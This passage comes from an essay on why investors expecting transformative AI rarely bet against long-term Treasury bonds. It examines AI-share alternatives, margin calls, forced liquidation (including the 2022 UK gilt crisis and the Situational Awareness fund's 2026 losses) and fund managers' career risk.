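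The profit is also weak evidence about AI, because a short seller who expected more government borrowing or persistent inflation would have made the same trade and earned the same $25.

### Why believers bought AI shares instead

Believers who invested in chipmakers did far better. According to Total Real Returns, the VanEck Semiconductor ETF returned 73% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. VanEck (2026) reports a further 25% return for 2026 up to 30 November, despite losses of about 14% in both October and November. By then, $100 invested at the start of 2023 had grown to about $448. Total Real Returns figures show that Nvidia shares were worth almost ten times as much after inflation on 13 November 2026 as at the start of 2023, despite a 32% fall since early October.

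A believer who kept $100 in Treasury bills and shorted $100 of LTPZ would have ended up with about $144. To match the semiconductor fund, they would have had to short about $1,300 of LTPZ for every $100 of their own money, and would have lost around 80% of that money by 1 February 2023.

This comparison relies on hindsight. In 2022, the semiconductor fund lost 34% and Nvidia lost 50%, while a short position in LTPZ gained about 33%. In January 2023, an investor who judged by recent results would have picked the bond short.

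There were good reasons to prefer shares to a bond short even before the results were known. Cameron Holmes, who commented on the essay, argued that climate change, demographics and geopolitics all affect long-term bonds and could wipe out a short position before transformative AI arrives. He thought bets on companies that supply or use AI offered higher expected returns and needed less capital. Those bets can also pay off if AI turns out to be merely a very successful industry, while the bond short needs investors to expect a change large enough to move interest rates. Someone who buys shares with their own money can't lose more than they paid, and can wait for years without borrowing.

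Some investors recommended both buying AI shares and shorting bonds. In *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, Noah Kreutter, who had worked in quantitative finance, described a portfolio for a slow AI takeoff that did both and also gained from volatility. The combination makes sense in theory, because a good bet on shares doesn't make a bet on bonds any worse. For example, a believer with logarithmic utility might see a 15% chance each year of a three-point repricing. After carry and the average loss from volatility, the bond short would have an expected return of about 2% a year above cash, with a volatility of 19%. If AI shares offer 15% above cash with a volatility of 35%, and the two bets are unrelated, the best position in each is its expected return above cash divided by the square of its volatility. The believer would then hold 1.2 times their wealth in AI shares and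 short bonds worth about 0.55 times their wealth.

The two positions together add up to more than the believer owns. If brokers' limits or the believer's own caution cap them at 100% of the believer's wealth, the best choice is to put everything into shares and short no bonds. Opportunity cost therefore rules out the bond short only when capital or borrowing capacity is scarce. The two bets may also be related, which affects how large the short should be. If rising yields tend to hurt AI shares, the short protects the rest of the portfolio and should be larger. If both bets depend on the same enthusiasm for AI, it should be smaller.

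The best-known fund run by believers, Situational Awareness, concentrated on AI shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024. He knew the argument about interest rates, since Chow and colleagues thank him first in the essay's acknowledgments. The fund's assets peaked at $45 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) reports that it gained 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026, then lost 67% in July when its lenders demanded more collateral. It then repaid its loans and closed all its short positions. By the end of September it again held shares in AI-related companies and options on others.

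The sizes of public funds show a similar preference, though people buy these funds for many reasons besides beliefs about transformative AI. VanEck's semiconductor fund held $60 billion in November 2026. TTT held $22 million, and LTPZ, the fund that believers were supposed to short, had $707 million in July, according to Pensions & Investments' *LTPZ* (2026). A believer with billions to invest would therefore have to use futures, swaps or borrowed bonds.

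An investor who puts all their money into chipmakers has no direct influence on the 30-year yield, however confident they are about AI. The yield can therefore stay low even when a group of believers is sure of its forecast and has bet heavily on it elsewhere. If those bets succeed, believers could eventually affect bonds because they would have more money to invest. Suppose they started with 0.5% of investors' wealth and held only the semiconductor fund, while everyone else's wealth grew by half. They would have had about 1.5% by late 2026. If they then turned to bonds, were as willing to take risk as other investors, and thought the yield should be three percentage points higher, they would raise it by less than 0.05 points.

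Opportunity cost is a weaker explanation for large hedge funds that trade Treasury futures every day and can borrow cheaply. They can make both bets, so if many of them had expected a three-point repricing within a few years, the appeal of Nvidia would not have kept them from shorting bonds.

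## Margin calls and forced liquidation

Hedge funds can bet on AI shares and against bonds at the same time because they borrow. Their lenders require them to always keep some of their own money behind their positions. A fund that falls short has to add cash or close positions, sometimes within hours, even if its forecast is good.

### Initial margin and daily settlement

Suppose a believer shorts $500,000 of 30-year Treasury bonds through a broker and puts up $100,000 of their own money, which is fivefold leverage. The broker requires a minimum deposit, called initial margin, to protect itself if the believer can't pay. The requirement is 10% of the position, or $50,000 at the start, and stays at that percentage while the position is open.

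At the end of each day, the broker revalues the position at current prices. If the 30-year yield has fallen by 0.1 percentage points, bonds with a duration of 15 have gained about 1.5%, and $7,500 leaves the believer's account. Futures exchanges settle gains and losses in the same way, through a clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers. When the account no longer covers the required margin, the broker makes a margin call. The believer has to add money, often by the next day, or the broker closes some or all of the position. By contrast, a bank can't ask a household with a fixed-rate mortgage for extra money when interest rates fall.

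Morningstar recorded a fall in the 30-year yield from 5.664% on 5 October 2026 to 5.295% on 23 November, which cost short sellers about 5.5% of their position. With fivefold leverage, the believer's payments over those seven weeks came to $27,700, more than a quarter of their capital.

The loss also raised the believer's leverage from 5 to 7.3, because buying back the bonds would now have cost $527,700 and the account held $72,300. To get back to 5, the believer would have had to buy back about $166,000 of bonds.

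Such a cut can come just before the yield rises. The yield had dropped to 5.309% by the end of October, and it climbed to 5.480% by 13 November before falling again. A believer who cut the position to restore fivefold leverage at the end of October would have earned about $9,400 from that climb, compared with $13,500 on the original position.

### How lenders decide what to demand

With a 10% requirement, the believer would have avoided a margin call that autumn, since $72,300 was 13.7% of the position. If the broker had raised the requirement to 15%, or $79,200, the believer would have had to add $6,900 or buy back bonds.

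Lenders tend to raise margin requirements just when traders are losing money. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen model this with a lender that sets the margin so that the loss before the next settlement will exceed it only rarely, say 1% of the time. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the margin has to be 2.33 times their standard deviation. A bond with a yearly volatility of 15% has a daily volatility of about 0.94%, so a lender that can close the position within a day needs a margin of 2.2%, which allows leverage of about 45 to 1. If volatility doubles, the margin doubles to 4.4%, and a trader using the maximum leverage has to close half the position even if the price is back where it started.

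Real margin increases can be larger. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a rise from $5,000 to $15,000 per futures contract during the stock market crash of October 1987. They also report that Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had estimated that the margin on top-rated commercial mortgages would rise from 2% to 10% in a severe crisis. A fund that had borrowed as much as possible against those mortgages would have to cut its leverage from 50 to 10.

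Treasury bonds allow even more borrowing. Liu and Longstaff (2000), in *Losing Money on Arbitrages*, note that a large institution may be able to borrow 99% of the bonds' value. An investor who expects transformative AI and can borrow on these terms could therefore take a position far too large to withstand the price changes of an ordinary month.

The table shows how far the yield has to fall to use up all of a short seller's capital. It assumes a 30-year bond with a starting yield of 5.3% and accounts for bond prices rising faster as yields fall. The last two columns also assume 15% volatility, no trend in bond prices, and a short seller who neither adds money nor trims the position.

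| Leverage | Fall in yield that uses up the capital | Chance of this within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 points | 1% | 23% |
| 3 | 1.8 points | 6% | 39% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 22% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 53% | 78% |
| 20 | 0.3 points | 74% | 88% |

At twentyfold leverage, the fall in yields in October and November 2026 alone would have wiped out a short seller's capital. Margin calls begin well before the capital runs out. With a 10% margin requirement, a short seller with fivefold leverage gets the first call after yields fall about 0.6 points, half the fall that would wipe out their capital. If most investors did not come to expect transformative AI until the sixth year, most short sellers who had started with fivefold leverage would already be out of the market.

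### A bet with a certain ending

Investors who expect transformative AI can't be sure that yields will ever rise, but certainty wouldn't remove their need for caution. Liu and Longstaff show this with an investor who knows exactly what a position will be worth on a known date and still, much of the time, borrows less than the lender allows.

In their example, two bonds will make identical payments but trade at $100 and $101. An investor buys the cheaper one and shorts the other, collecting the $1 difference. If the investor holds the position until the bonds mature, that $1 is profit. But if the gap widens to $3 before then and the investor has to close the position, the investor loses $2.

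In the model, the gap A changes over a short time dt by

dA = −αA/(T − t) · dt + σ dZ

The first term pulls the gap towards zero, and the pull strengthens as the final date T approaches. α sets how strong it is. The second term is random, and σ here measures how much the gap fluctuates. For every pair of bonds in the position, the investor must have at least λ dollars of their own money. An investor with wealth W and logarithmic utility then chooses a number of pairs equal to

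W · (r + α/(T − t)) · |A| / σ²

where r is the interest rate, unless this exceeds the limit W/λ, in which case they go to the limit. The rule divides the expected gain by the variance.

For example, an investor might have $100 and face a margin of $1 per pair and an interest rate of 6%, with α and σ both equal to 1. With a year to go and a gap of 50 cents, the investor holds 53 pairs under the rule, although the lender would allow 100. The investor holds all 100 only if the gap exceeds 94 cents. With six months to go, the pull is almost twice as strong, and a gap of 50 cents is just large enough for the investor to hold all 100.

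The investor holds back to have money left if the gap widens, since a wider gap would be a better opportunity. But an investor already at the lender's limit loses money when the gap widens, and the lender's rule then forces them to shrink their position, so they gain less when the gap closes.

Liu and Longstaff simulated thousands of paths for an investor who follows the best strategy. The portfolio typically fell below its starting value at some point on more than 96% of the paths. Its average low point ranged from about $60 to $98 per $100 invested, depending on the assumptions, and on some paths it lost over 75% in the first quarter of the period. Portfolios with large early losses tended to finish with less, even though the price gap always closed. Always taking the largest permitted position raised average profits, but it made outcomes so much more variable that a cautious investor would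 have been worse off.

Believers are in a weaker position than this investor, since nothing guarantees that yields will rise or by what date. But suppose a believer knew that the 30-year yield would go from 5.3% to 8.3% over the next ten years. The bond's price would fall by 33%, or about 3.3% of its original price a year. Carry costs 1.3 points a year, leaving an expected annual gain of 2%. Dividing that by the variance, 0.15², gives a short position worth about 0.9 times the believer's wealth. If the same rise were due within one year, the position would be 14 times their wealth.

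In this rough translation of the model, a believer in transformative AI who expects a distant repricing and sizes the bet sensibly would rarely get a margin call, because the position would be small enough to need little or no borrowing. Margin calls are mainly a danger to believers who expect yields to rise soon or who bet too much.

Investors can easily use too much leverage when the expected gain is small. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, cites John Kelly's result that there is a best amount of leverage, and warns that an investor who uses at least twice that amount will eventually lose everything. For the believer with a ten-year forecast, twice the best amount is only 1.8 times their wealth. If they kept their leverage at five, their capital would shrink relative to cash by about a sixth a year on a typical path, even though their forecast was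 correct.

### When losses and margins feed each other

In Liu and Longstaff's model, the investor is too small to affect prices and the margin per pair never changes. Brunnermeier and Pedersen drop both assumptions. In their model, some customers want to sell before others are ready to buy. Speculators with limited capital buy in the meantime, and lenders set the margin.

The lenders see prices but don't know what an asset is really worth. If the price drops sharply, they can't tell whether bad news has arrived or buyers are temporarily scarce. In either case they expect larger price swings and ask for more margin. In the numerical example, the margin per share is roughly

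2.33 × (10 + 0.3 × latest price change)

The price was $130, and the asset is now worth $120. Customers want to sell 30 shares, and speculators have $900. If the price falls to $120, the margin after that $10 change is about $30 per share, so the speculators can buy about 30 shares. That covers what customers want to sell, and the price stays at $120.

But the price could also go much lower. At $100 it has changed by $30, and the margin rises to about $44. The same $900 now covers the margin on only about 20 shares, while customers still want to sell about 25. A price $20 below the true value ought to attract buyers, but they can no longer borrow enough. The price stops falling at about $94, where fewer customers are willing to sell and lenders start to suspect that the drop is temporary. Both $120 and $94 are stable prices. If the speculators first lose $150 on something else, only the low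 price is possible.

Two kinds of feedback are at work. Higher margins force speculators to sell, which moves the price and raises margins again. Speculators who already own the asset also lose money as the price falls, and have to sell more to meet the requirement. Brunnermeier and Pedersen write the effect of one lost dollar on the price as

1/(k − l) = 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

Each term is one more round of forced selling. k reflects the margin and how readily customers step in when the price moves, and l is the strength of the feedback. With k at 10 and no feedback, a one-dollar loss moves the price by 10 cents. Feedback of 3 from rising margins raises that to 14 cents, and feedback of 4 from losses raises it to 17. With both, l is 7 and the price moves by 33 cents, so together they add about 23 cents, roughly twice the sum of what each adds alone.

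When bond prices rise, lenders demand more collateral from short sellers. Short sellers then buy bonds to close their positions, which pushes prices up further. Traders call this a short squeeze.

Believers in transformative AI could hardly cause a short squeeze in Treasuries on their own. Suppose they had shorted $100 billion of long bonds with fivefold leverage in early October 2026 and restored that leverage in late November. They would have had to buy back a little over $30 billion of bonds. If $100 billion of purchases lowers the 30-year yield by 2 to 6 basis points, this would have lowered it by another one or two basis points, on top of the 37 it had already fallen. Hurried purchases move prices more than patient ones, but even an effect several times larger would be modest. The danger comes from other traders who hold the same position for different reasons.

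Brunnermeier and Pedersen also consider lenders who know what the asset is worth. These lenders ask for less margin as the price moves further from that value, because they expect the speculator to profit when it returns. A lender who shared the believers' forecast would likewise ask for less margin if yields fell. Most lenders don't share it, so they see only a client losing money in a volatile market.

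### The British pension funds of September 2022

The clearest case of forced liquidation in long-term government bonds involved investors who held the opposite position from believers in transformative AI. British pension funds had promised payments decades ahead, many of them tied to inflation, and wanted long-term and inflation-linked gilts (British government bonds) to match. Many also wanted to keep money in shares, so they used liability-driven investment funds, which borrow to hold more gilts than their clients' money alone could buy.

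On 23 September 2022, the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The 30-year gilt yield rose from about 3.8% the day before to about 5% on 27 September. A fund might have started with £100 of capital and £300 of gilts with a duration of 20. The 1.2-point rise would have cut the value of its gilts to about £236, leaving £36 of capital and raising its leverage from 3 to 6.6. To get back to 3, the fund would have needed another £43 from its clients or had to sell £128 of gilts. Many funds had to reduce their leverage at once, and their gilt sales pushed yields up further.

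The pension funds ran short of collateral even though higher yields had lowered the present value of the pensions they owed. Many schemes were closer to being fully funded after the crisis than before it, but they needed collateral within days, and the benefit to their finances would arrive over decades.

On 28 September the Bank of England said it would buy long-term gilts, at up to £5 billion a day until 14 October, for a possible total of £65 billion. It later added inflation-linked gilts and bought £19.3 billion in all. The 30-year yield fell by about one percentage point on the day of the announcement.

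If yields began to rise because investors expected AI to transform the economy, leveraged bondholders might have to sell, as they did in this episode. Their selling would make yields rise faster and further than the change in opinion alone would, which would help believers. But believers could also lose heavily in a sudden reversal like the one that followed. A one-point fall in yields in a day raises the price of a 30-year gilt by roughly a sixth, so someone who had shorted gilts the evening before with sixfold leverage would have lost about all their capital. Central banks are most likely to step in when yields jump, which is when believers expect to collect their profit.

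### The squeeze of October 2026

Four years later, investors who had bet against bonds came under pressure. Inflation, a strong economy and heavy borrowing, some of it to finance AI, had pushed ten-year US yields up over seven months to their highest level in more than two decades. In mid-October, worries about AI companies led investors to sell shares and buy Treasuries (The Straits Times, *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles*, 2026). The ten-year yield fell by about 17 basis points in a week.

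Trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and short what has been falling, had begun the week with extremely large short positions in Treasury futures. They bought some back, which added to the rally. Ten-year notes, which had a duration of about 7.7, gained about 1.3% that week, so a short seller with twentyfold leverage would have lost about a quarter of their capital.

That is mild compared with September 2022, and wider short-covering was still only a possibility when the week ended. But the cause of the fall in yields matters to believers. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, fell by 5.5% in the same week. A believer with $100 in those shares and a $100 short position in ten-year notes would have lost money on both, almost $7 in total.

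A bet on AI shares and a bet against long-term bonds can lose money together because AI companies borrow so much. Large companies with good credit ratings, led by technology firms, had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds in 2026. If investors lose faith in AI, companies borrow and build less, inflation may ease, and yields fall along with AI shares. A believer may then have to sell shares at a low price to meet a margin call on the bond position, or close the bond position at a loss to meet a margin call on the shares. Shares and yields don't always fall together. On 16 October, a jump in the oil price caused shares and Treasuries to fall together for part of the day, which would have helped the short position while the shares lost value.

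### Situational Awareness in July 2026

The best-documented margin calls on investors who expect transformative AI were on a portfolio of shares. At the start of July, the fund Situational Awareness held $160 of shares and had shorted another $100 for every $100 of its investors' money, according to Mint's account of a letter from the fund's founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fund owned shares in memory-chip makers and had shorted software and outsourcing companies that it expected AI to replace.

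Both sides of the portfolio lost money. Shares in the chipmakers SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55% to 65%, and some of the software companies rose by as much as 50%. The fund had shorted another chipmaker, Micron, but its fall of about 30% offset only some of the losses. With this much leverage, an average fall of 35% in the shares the fund owned and a rise of 11% in those it had shorted would be enough to produce July's 67% loss.

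The loss raised the fund's leverage, as a loss on a bond short would. If the $160 of shares had fallen by 30% and the short positions hadn't moved, the investors' $100 would have become $52. The fund would then have held $2.15 of shares and $1.92 of short positions for every dollar of capital.

Goldman Sachs, one of the fund's main lenders, demanded repayment of some of its loans, according to Business Standard's *Inside the meltdown of an AI wunderkind's high-flying hedge fund*. The fund could repay only by selling quickly. Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought about $16 billion of shares in a single block. Business Standard puts the total sold at roughly $20 billion. One investor told Reuters that only a few firms could have taken on so much risk (*With Situational Awareness AI deal, Citadel's Griffin rides to the rescue again*).

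The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) reports a discount of 10%, or $1.6 billion on $16 billion. Within about a week, the cloud company CoreWeave, one of the fund's main holdings, had risen by 47%, the memory maker SanDisk by 33% and SK Hynix by 19%. Aschenbrenner concedes in his letter that the fund should have lost a little over 50% in July. On that estimate, the fund's handling of its positions cost investors up to a third of what they would otherwise have had left. As the fund's manager, however, he has reasons to blame the sale more than the bet.

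Reports disagree on whether the fund peaked at $45 billion. Mint and cash.ch's *Margin Calls bei Situational Awareness* give that figure, while Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* gives $40 billion. Business Standard reports around $30 billion at the start of July, and the Wall Street Journal's *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) gives well over $20 billion. By the end of the month, $8 billion remained according to Business Standard, and about $10 billion according to cash.ch. A 67% loss would reduce $30 billion to about $10 billion but $45 billion to about $15 billion, so $30 billion fits best. The higher figures may include borrowed money.

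Long-term Treasuries are much easier to trade than these shares, so a fund that had to buy back $16 billion of them would lose far less than 10% on the transaction. But they are also less volatile, so lenders allow more leverage, and a fund that uses it can lose just as much. A fund that shorted 30-year Treasuries with twelvefold leverage would have lost about two-thirds of its capital between 5 October and 23 November 2026.

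Brown argues that the fund's banks let it borrow too freely while it was winning and protected themselves once it began to lose. Sen and Shetti reported in September, in *JPMorgan cut off Situational Awareness lending after AI losses, source says*, that JPMorgan stopped lending to the fund altogether after the crisis. The same lender behaviour applies to leveraged bond positions, so a believer who loses a position to margin calls may be unable to rebuild it, even if the price has become more attractive.

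### Bets that lenders cannot close

Situational Awareness kept its stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Brown points out that no bank would lend against these unlisted shares, so no bank could force the fund to sell them. In September the fund spent about $315 million on call options, which pay out only if share prices rise a lot.

An investor who expects transformative AI can bet against bonds without risking a margin call by buying put options, which give the right to sell a bond at a fixed price until a certain date. The buyer pays once, at the start, and can't lose more than that. Suppose a 30-year bond trades at $100 and the option gives the right to sell it for $80 in a year. At a volatility of 15%, the standard pricing formula values the option at about 50 cents. If the yield has jumped from 5.3% to 8.3% by then, the bond is worth $67 and the option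 pays $13.

The option is worth buying if the chance of such a jump is at least 4% to 5% a year, assuming again that a dollar is worth 80% as much by then. The short position required at least an 11% chance after accounting for volatility. But the option pays nothing unless the yield rises by more than about 1.6 points within the year, so if repricing is slow, an investor could buy one option after another and have each expire worthless. Real options also cost more than the formula implies, because the dealers who sell them know that bond prices sometimes jump. The investor also depends on the dealer remaining solvent after the jump.

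## Fund managers, their clients and career risk

Buying put options avoids the danger of a margin call, but a manager who buys them with clients' money still has to explain the cost to them every year. Most clients can't evaluate a forecast about AI themselves, so they judge the manager by results and may withdraw their money after a bad year, even if the bet has become more attractive.

### Clients who respond to losses

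Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, model a market with one asset and three periods. The asset's true value is V, which specialist managers know and their clients don't. Less rational investors, called noise traders, are too pessimistic and spend only V − S₁ on the asset in period 1. The managers start with F₁ of clients' money and invest D₁ of it. With one unit of the asset for sale, the price is

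p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

In period 2 the noise traders either recognize the true value or become more pessimistic. If they become more pessimistic, the managers invest everything they have left, F₂, because the price is certain to return to V in period 3. The price in period 2 is then

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

How much the managers have left depends on how the bet has gone so far:

F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

The term in brackets is the fraction by which the price has fallen, and a measures how clients respond. If a is 1, the managers' funds shrink only by their investment losses. If a is 2, clients withdraw another dollar for every dollar lost. After a gain, clients add money.

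In Shleifer and Vishny's example, scaled up to a true value of $100, the managers have $20, a is 1.2, and pessimism reduces the noise traders' demand by $30 in period 1 and $40 in period 2. If the managers invest all $20 at once, the price in period 1 is $90, and they can expect to earn 11% by period 3. In period 2, the deeper pessimism lowers the price to about $76.40. At that price the asset is certain to return 31%, but the managers have only $16.40 left and have to sell some of what they own.

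The table changes the clients' response and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| What clients do after each dollar lost | Price in period 2 | Managers' money | Profit still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it (a = 0) | $80.00 | $20.00 | 25% |
| Nothing (a = 1) | $77.10 | $17.10 | 30% |
| Withdraw 20 cents (a = 1.2) | $76.40 | $16.40 | 31% |
| Withdraw $1 (a = 2) | $72.00 | $12.00 | 39% |
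| Withdraw $2 (a = 3) | $60.00 | $0 | 67% |

Clients can reasonably withdraw money after a loss, because they can't tell whether it came from bad luck, a mispricing that has grown, or a manager's lack of skill. If they knew the manager was skilled, a loss would be a reason to invest more.

Managers who foresee withdrawals may hold back some cash from the start. In the example, a dollar invested at $90 earns 11 cents by period 3. If the price drops in period 2, a dollar kept in cash can buy at $76.40 and earn 31 cents, which is 20 cents more. Managers keep some cash if they put the chance of a further drop above about 35%. If they put the chance at 50%, they invest only $17.40, and the period 1 price is $87.40 instead of $90.

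### The same problem with 30-year bonds

Suppose a believer runs a fund with $1 billion of clients' money and shorts $1 billion of 30-year Treasuries at a yield of 5.3%, expecting it to reach 8.3%. The yield first falls to 4.3%. The bonds gain 16.8%, so the fund loses $168 million. If a is 2, clients withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost, which takes out another $168 million. The fund now has $664 million and a short position worth $1,168 million. To reduce the position to the size of the fund, the manager buys back $504 million of bonds.

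At this point a rise in the yield to 8.3% would cut the bonds' price by 43%, compared with 33% at the start. But the manager is short only 57% as many bonds as at the start. If the yield then reaches 8.3%, the fund finishes about $115 million ahead before carry. It would have made $330 million if it had kept its original position.

The analogy is weakest on timing. In the model the price returns to its true value in period 3, so a client who leaves early is certainly making a mistake. Nobody can give a believer's clients such a date, and clients who leave may be right to do so. The manager should have doubts too, and Shleifer and Vishny note that managers who are unsure of their own strategy may abandon it after poor returns, even if no client has complained.

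The managers in the example own more than a fifth of the asset, so their forced sales push the price further from its true value. Funds run by believers in transformative AI are far too small for their forced sales to have this effect in the Treasury market.

Shleifer and Vishny expected professional arbitrage to work fairly well in bond markets, where traders can compare securities whose payments are nearly certain and often profit quickly. A bet on AI is different because it depends on comparing a bond's yield with a forecast that may take decades to test. It is more like their stock market example of buying shares that are cheap relative to book value. That strategy beat the S&P 500 only about 60% of the time over one year, although its record over five years was much better.

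A manager who expects transformative AI has worse odds than that at an early review. Suppose the manager correctly expects the 30-year yield to rise by three percentage points over ten years. After carry, a short position as large as the fund earns about 2% a year more than cash, with 15% volatility.

| Years until the review | Chance that the fund is behind cash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 41% |
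| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 34% |

If clients dismiss the manager as soon as the fund falls 15% behind cash, the chance that they do so within three years is about half. Waiting for a sudden repricing is no easier. If the chance of one is 10% each year, the chance that it happens is 27% within three years and 65% within ten.

### Being wrong alone

Managers also worry about how they compare with one another. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore their own information. In the model, one manager decides first and a second watches before deciding. Each may be skilled or unskilled, and nobody, including the managers, knows which.

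An example with invented numbers shows why the second manager copies. Half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers all see the same signal about whether yields will rise, and it is right 80% of the time. Unskilled managers see the equivalent of a coin toss. If each manager follows their own signal, clients can work out afterwards how likely it is that the second manager is skilled:

| Result for the second manager | Chance that they are skilled |
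|---|---|
| Right, like the first | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, like the first | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Being wrong alone is so damaging because two skilled managers would never have disagreed. If the second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and yields are as likely to rise as not. A second manager who acts on the signal ends up with an average reputation of 33%, while one who copies the first manager keeps a reputation of 50%, because clients who expect copying learn nothing from it.

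In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that when people already consider one outcome more likely, managers may copy each other even if their errors are unrelated. Scharfstein and Stein had thought that copying required skilled managers to make the same mistakes, but it usually doesn't.

The comment also shows that, in a simple version of the model, a manager who cares only about reputation acts on a signal only if the outcome it points to is at least 50% likely. A believer's bet can be worth making at much lower odds. With a 30% chance of a three-percentage-point rise in yields within three years, shorting 30-year bonds gains about 10% of the position on average and costs about 9% in carry and volatility. Such a manager would still look wrong 70% of the time, and so would decline the bet even without seeing another manager's decision.

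Pay can have a similar effect. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes a model by Maug and Naik in which a manager's pay rises with the fund's return and falls as the return of a benchmark, such as an index, rises. The manager moves towards the benchmark's portfolio, partly to learn from it and partly because falling behind the benchmark lowers the manager's pay.

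Clients often keep managers close to their benchmark by limiting tracking error, the standard deviation of the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's. Suppose a pension fund hires a manager to run a portfolio against a bond index with a duration of 6 and allows a tracking error of 1% a year. If yields typically move by one percentage point a year, the manager can cut the portfolio's duration no lower than 5. If yields then rose by three points, the portfolio would end up about 3% ahead of the index.

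That cut has the same effect on the market as selling $50 million of bonds with a duration of 20. Short sales of $100 billion would move the 30-year yield by a few basis points, and managers who together run $2 trillion would all have to use their full allowance in the same direction to match them. Managers also have other uses for the allowance, such as acting on inflation forecasts that clients can check within a year or two.

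The direct evidence for herding is weak. Bikhchandani and Sharma report a study of 341 managers who invested US pension and endowment money in shares between 1985 and 1989, and another of 274 mutual funds. If 100 funds traded a typical share in a given quarter, only two or three more traded in the same direction than chance would predict. But these studies looked at individual shares, where managers can seldom see each other's trades quickly enough to copy them. Bikhchandani and Sharma think managers are more likely to copy each other's investments in whole industries or countries. Decisions about exposure to long-term interest rates may be closer to those than to decisions about individual shares.

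### The long bet against Japanese government bonds

Foreign fund managers spent decades betting that yields on Japanese government bonds would rise. Their argument was plausible, since Japan's government debt had grown to more than 200% of GDP, and Lyon writes in *‘Liz Truss-lite’: Is Japan in the midst of a sovereign debt crisis?* that they thought bond prices were unsustainably high. But the Bank of Japan held interest rates near zero and bought huge amounts of bonds, and yields stayed low. The losses were so bad that traders named the bet the widow-maker, according to River Akira Davis in *How the world’s most boring market became a ‘battlefield’*.

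All but the last two yields below come from Davis, CEIC's *Japan Long Term Interest Rate*, FRED's *Interest Rates* and, for September 2025, TheGlobalEconomy.com's page on *Japan*. The last two come from News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Interest Rate Climbs to 3.115%, Highest in 30 Years* and the German market report *Japan-Anleihen*.

| Date | Ten-year Japanese yield |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 8% |
| 1992 | 5% |
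| January 1999 | 2.10% |
| June 2014 | 0.54% |
| August 2019 | −0.28% |
| September 2024 | 0.85% |
| September 2025 | 1.65% |
| 25 September 2026 | 3.115% |
| 3 December 2026 | 2.75% |

A trader who sold a ten-year bond short in January 1999 and held the position until the bond matured paid about 2.1% a year and earned almost nothing on the cash, losing roughly 21% of the position. A trader who kept rolling over the position until September 2026 would probably also have lost money. The ten-year yield was by then about one percentage point higher than in January 1999, a gain of some 9% for the short seller, but carry of only half a point a year would have cost 14% over the period. A trader who started in September 2025 gained about 11% from the rise in yields within a year.

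The policy change these traders had been waiting for came in March 2024, when the Bank of Japan ended negative interest rates and stopped steering the ten-year yield, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance. Yields rose over the next two years, but unevenly. After US tariff announcements in April 2025, banks and hedge funds had to close leveraged bets on Japanese interest rates. A trader quoted in Risk.net's *Yen rates losses from tariff drama top $1 billion* put the losses at more than $1 billion. The ten-year yield averaged 1.49% in March, 1.31% in April and 1.50% in May, so a short seller who could keep the position open through April lost almost nothing.

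In October 2025, Sanae Takaichi unexpectedly won the leadership of Japan's ruling party. She favoured low interest rates, and traders who had bet on the Bank of Japan raising them lost an estimated $300 million, according to *Hedge funds cut BoJ bets after torrid year in yen rates*. Hedge funds reduced their positions. Takaichi's spending plans then drove long-term yields up, and the 30-year yield rose more than a quarter of a percentage point in one day in January 2026.

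Some managers did profit from betting against Japanese government bonds. The Star's *Japan’s bond widows are finally having their day* (2026) reports that Jordan Rochester of the bank Mizuho had been betting on higher yields since the previous June. NDTV Profit's *Jupiter's Nash Turns Japan Bond Convert After Takaichi Win* reports that Mark Nash of Jupiter Asset Management closed a short position in February 2026 that he had held for a long time. His fund had returned 7.6% in a year, which put it in the top tenth of its peers. But the ten-year yield, which averaged 2.11% in February in FRED's data, had risen another full point by late September.

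Thirty-year bonds are the closest match to the believers' bet. YCharts' *Japan 30 Year Government Bond Interest Rate* shows their yield rising from 3.02% to 3.97% in the year to 30 July 2026. A short seller would have made about 13% after paying the coupons. The yield was still at 3.995% on 3 December, according to Yicai's *日本30年期国债收益率上升4.5个基点* (2026).

Investors seem to have put more money into bets against Japanese government bonds as those bets made profits. UA.News' *Asset managers in Japan scale back bets on decline in government bonds* reports that the number of outstanding futures contracts on the bonds peaked at about 211,000 in September 2026, when the yield also peaked, and then fell to about 186,000 as investors closed short positions. This is consistent with Shleifer and Vishny's formula, in which clients add money after gains. If US yields began to rise because investors expected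 transformative AI, clients might likewise give short sellers more money and speed up the repricing.

Japan shows how long a bet on higher yields can keep losing money, but it is less useful for measuring client pressure. For most of those years the forecast was wrong, and an investor with no clients would have lost the same amount. Short sellers also faced a central bank that could buy bonds without limit. The losses of 2025 are better evidence, because the traders who took them were right about the direction of yields that year and still had to close their positions.

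### Investors without impatient clients

A family office, which manages one rich family's wealth, can hold a losing position for as long as the family agrees. University endowments and charitable foundations have no clients who can withdraw money, but their investment committees compare results with those of similar institutions. Endowments and foundations also have to pay for scholarships and grants every year, and they often hire outside managers, from whom they can withdraw money after losses.

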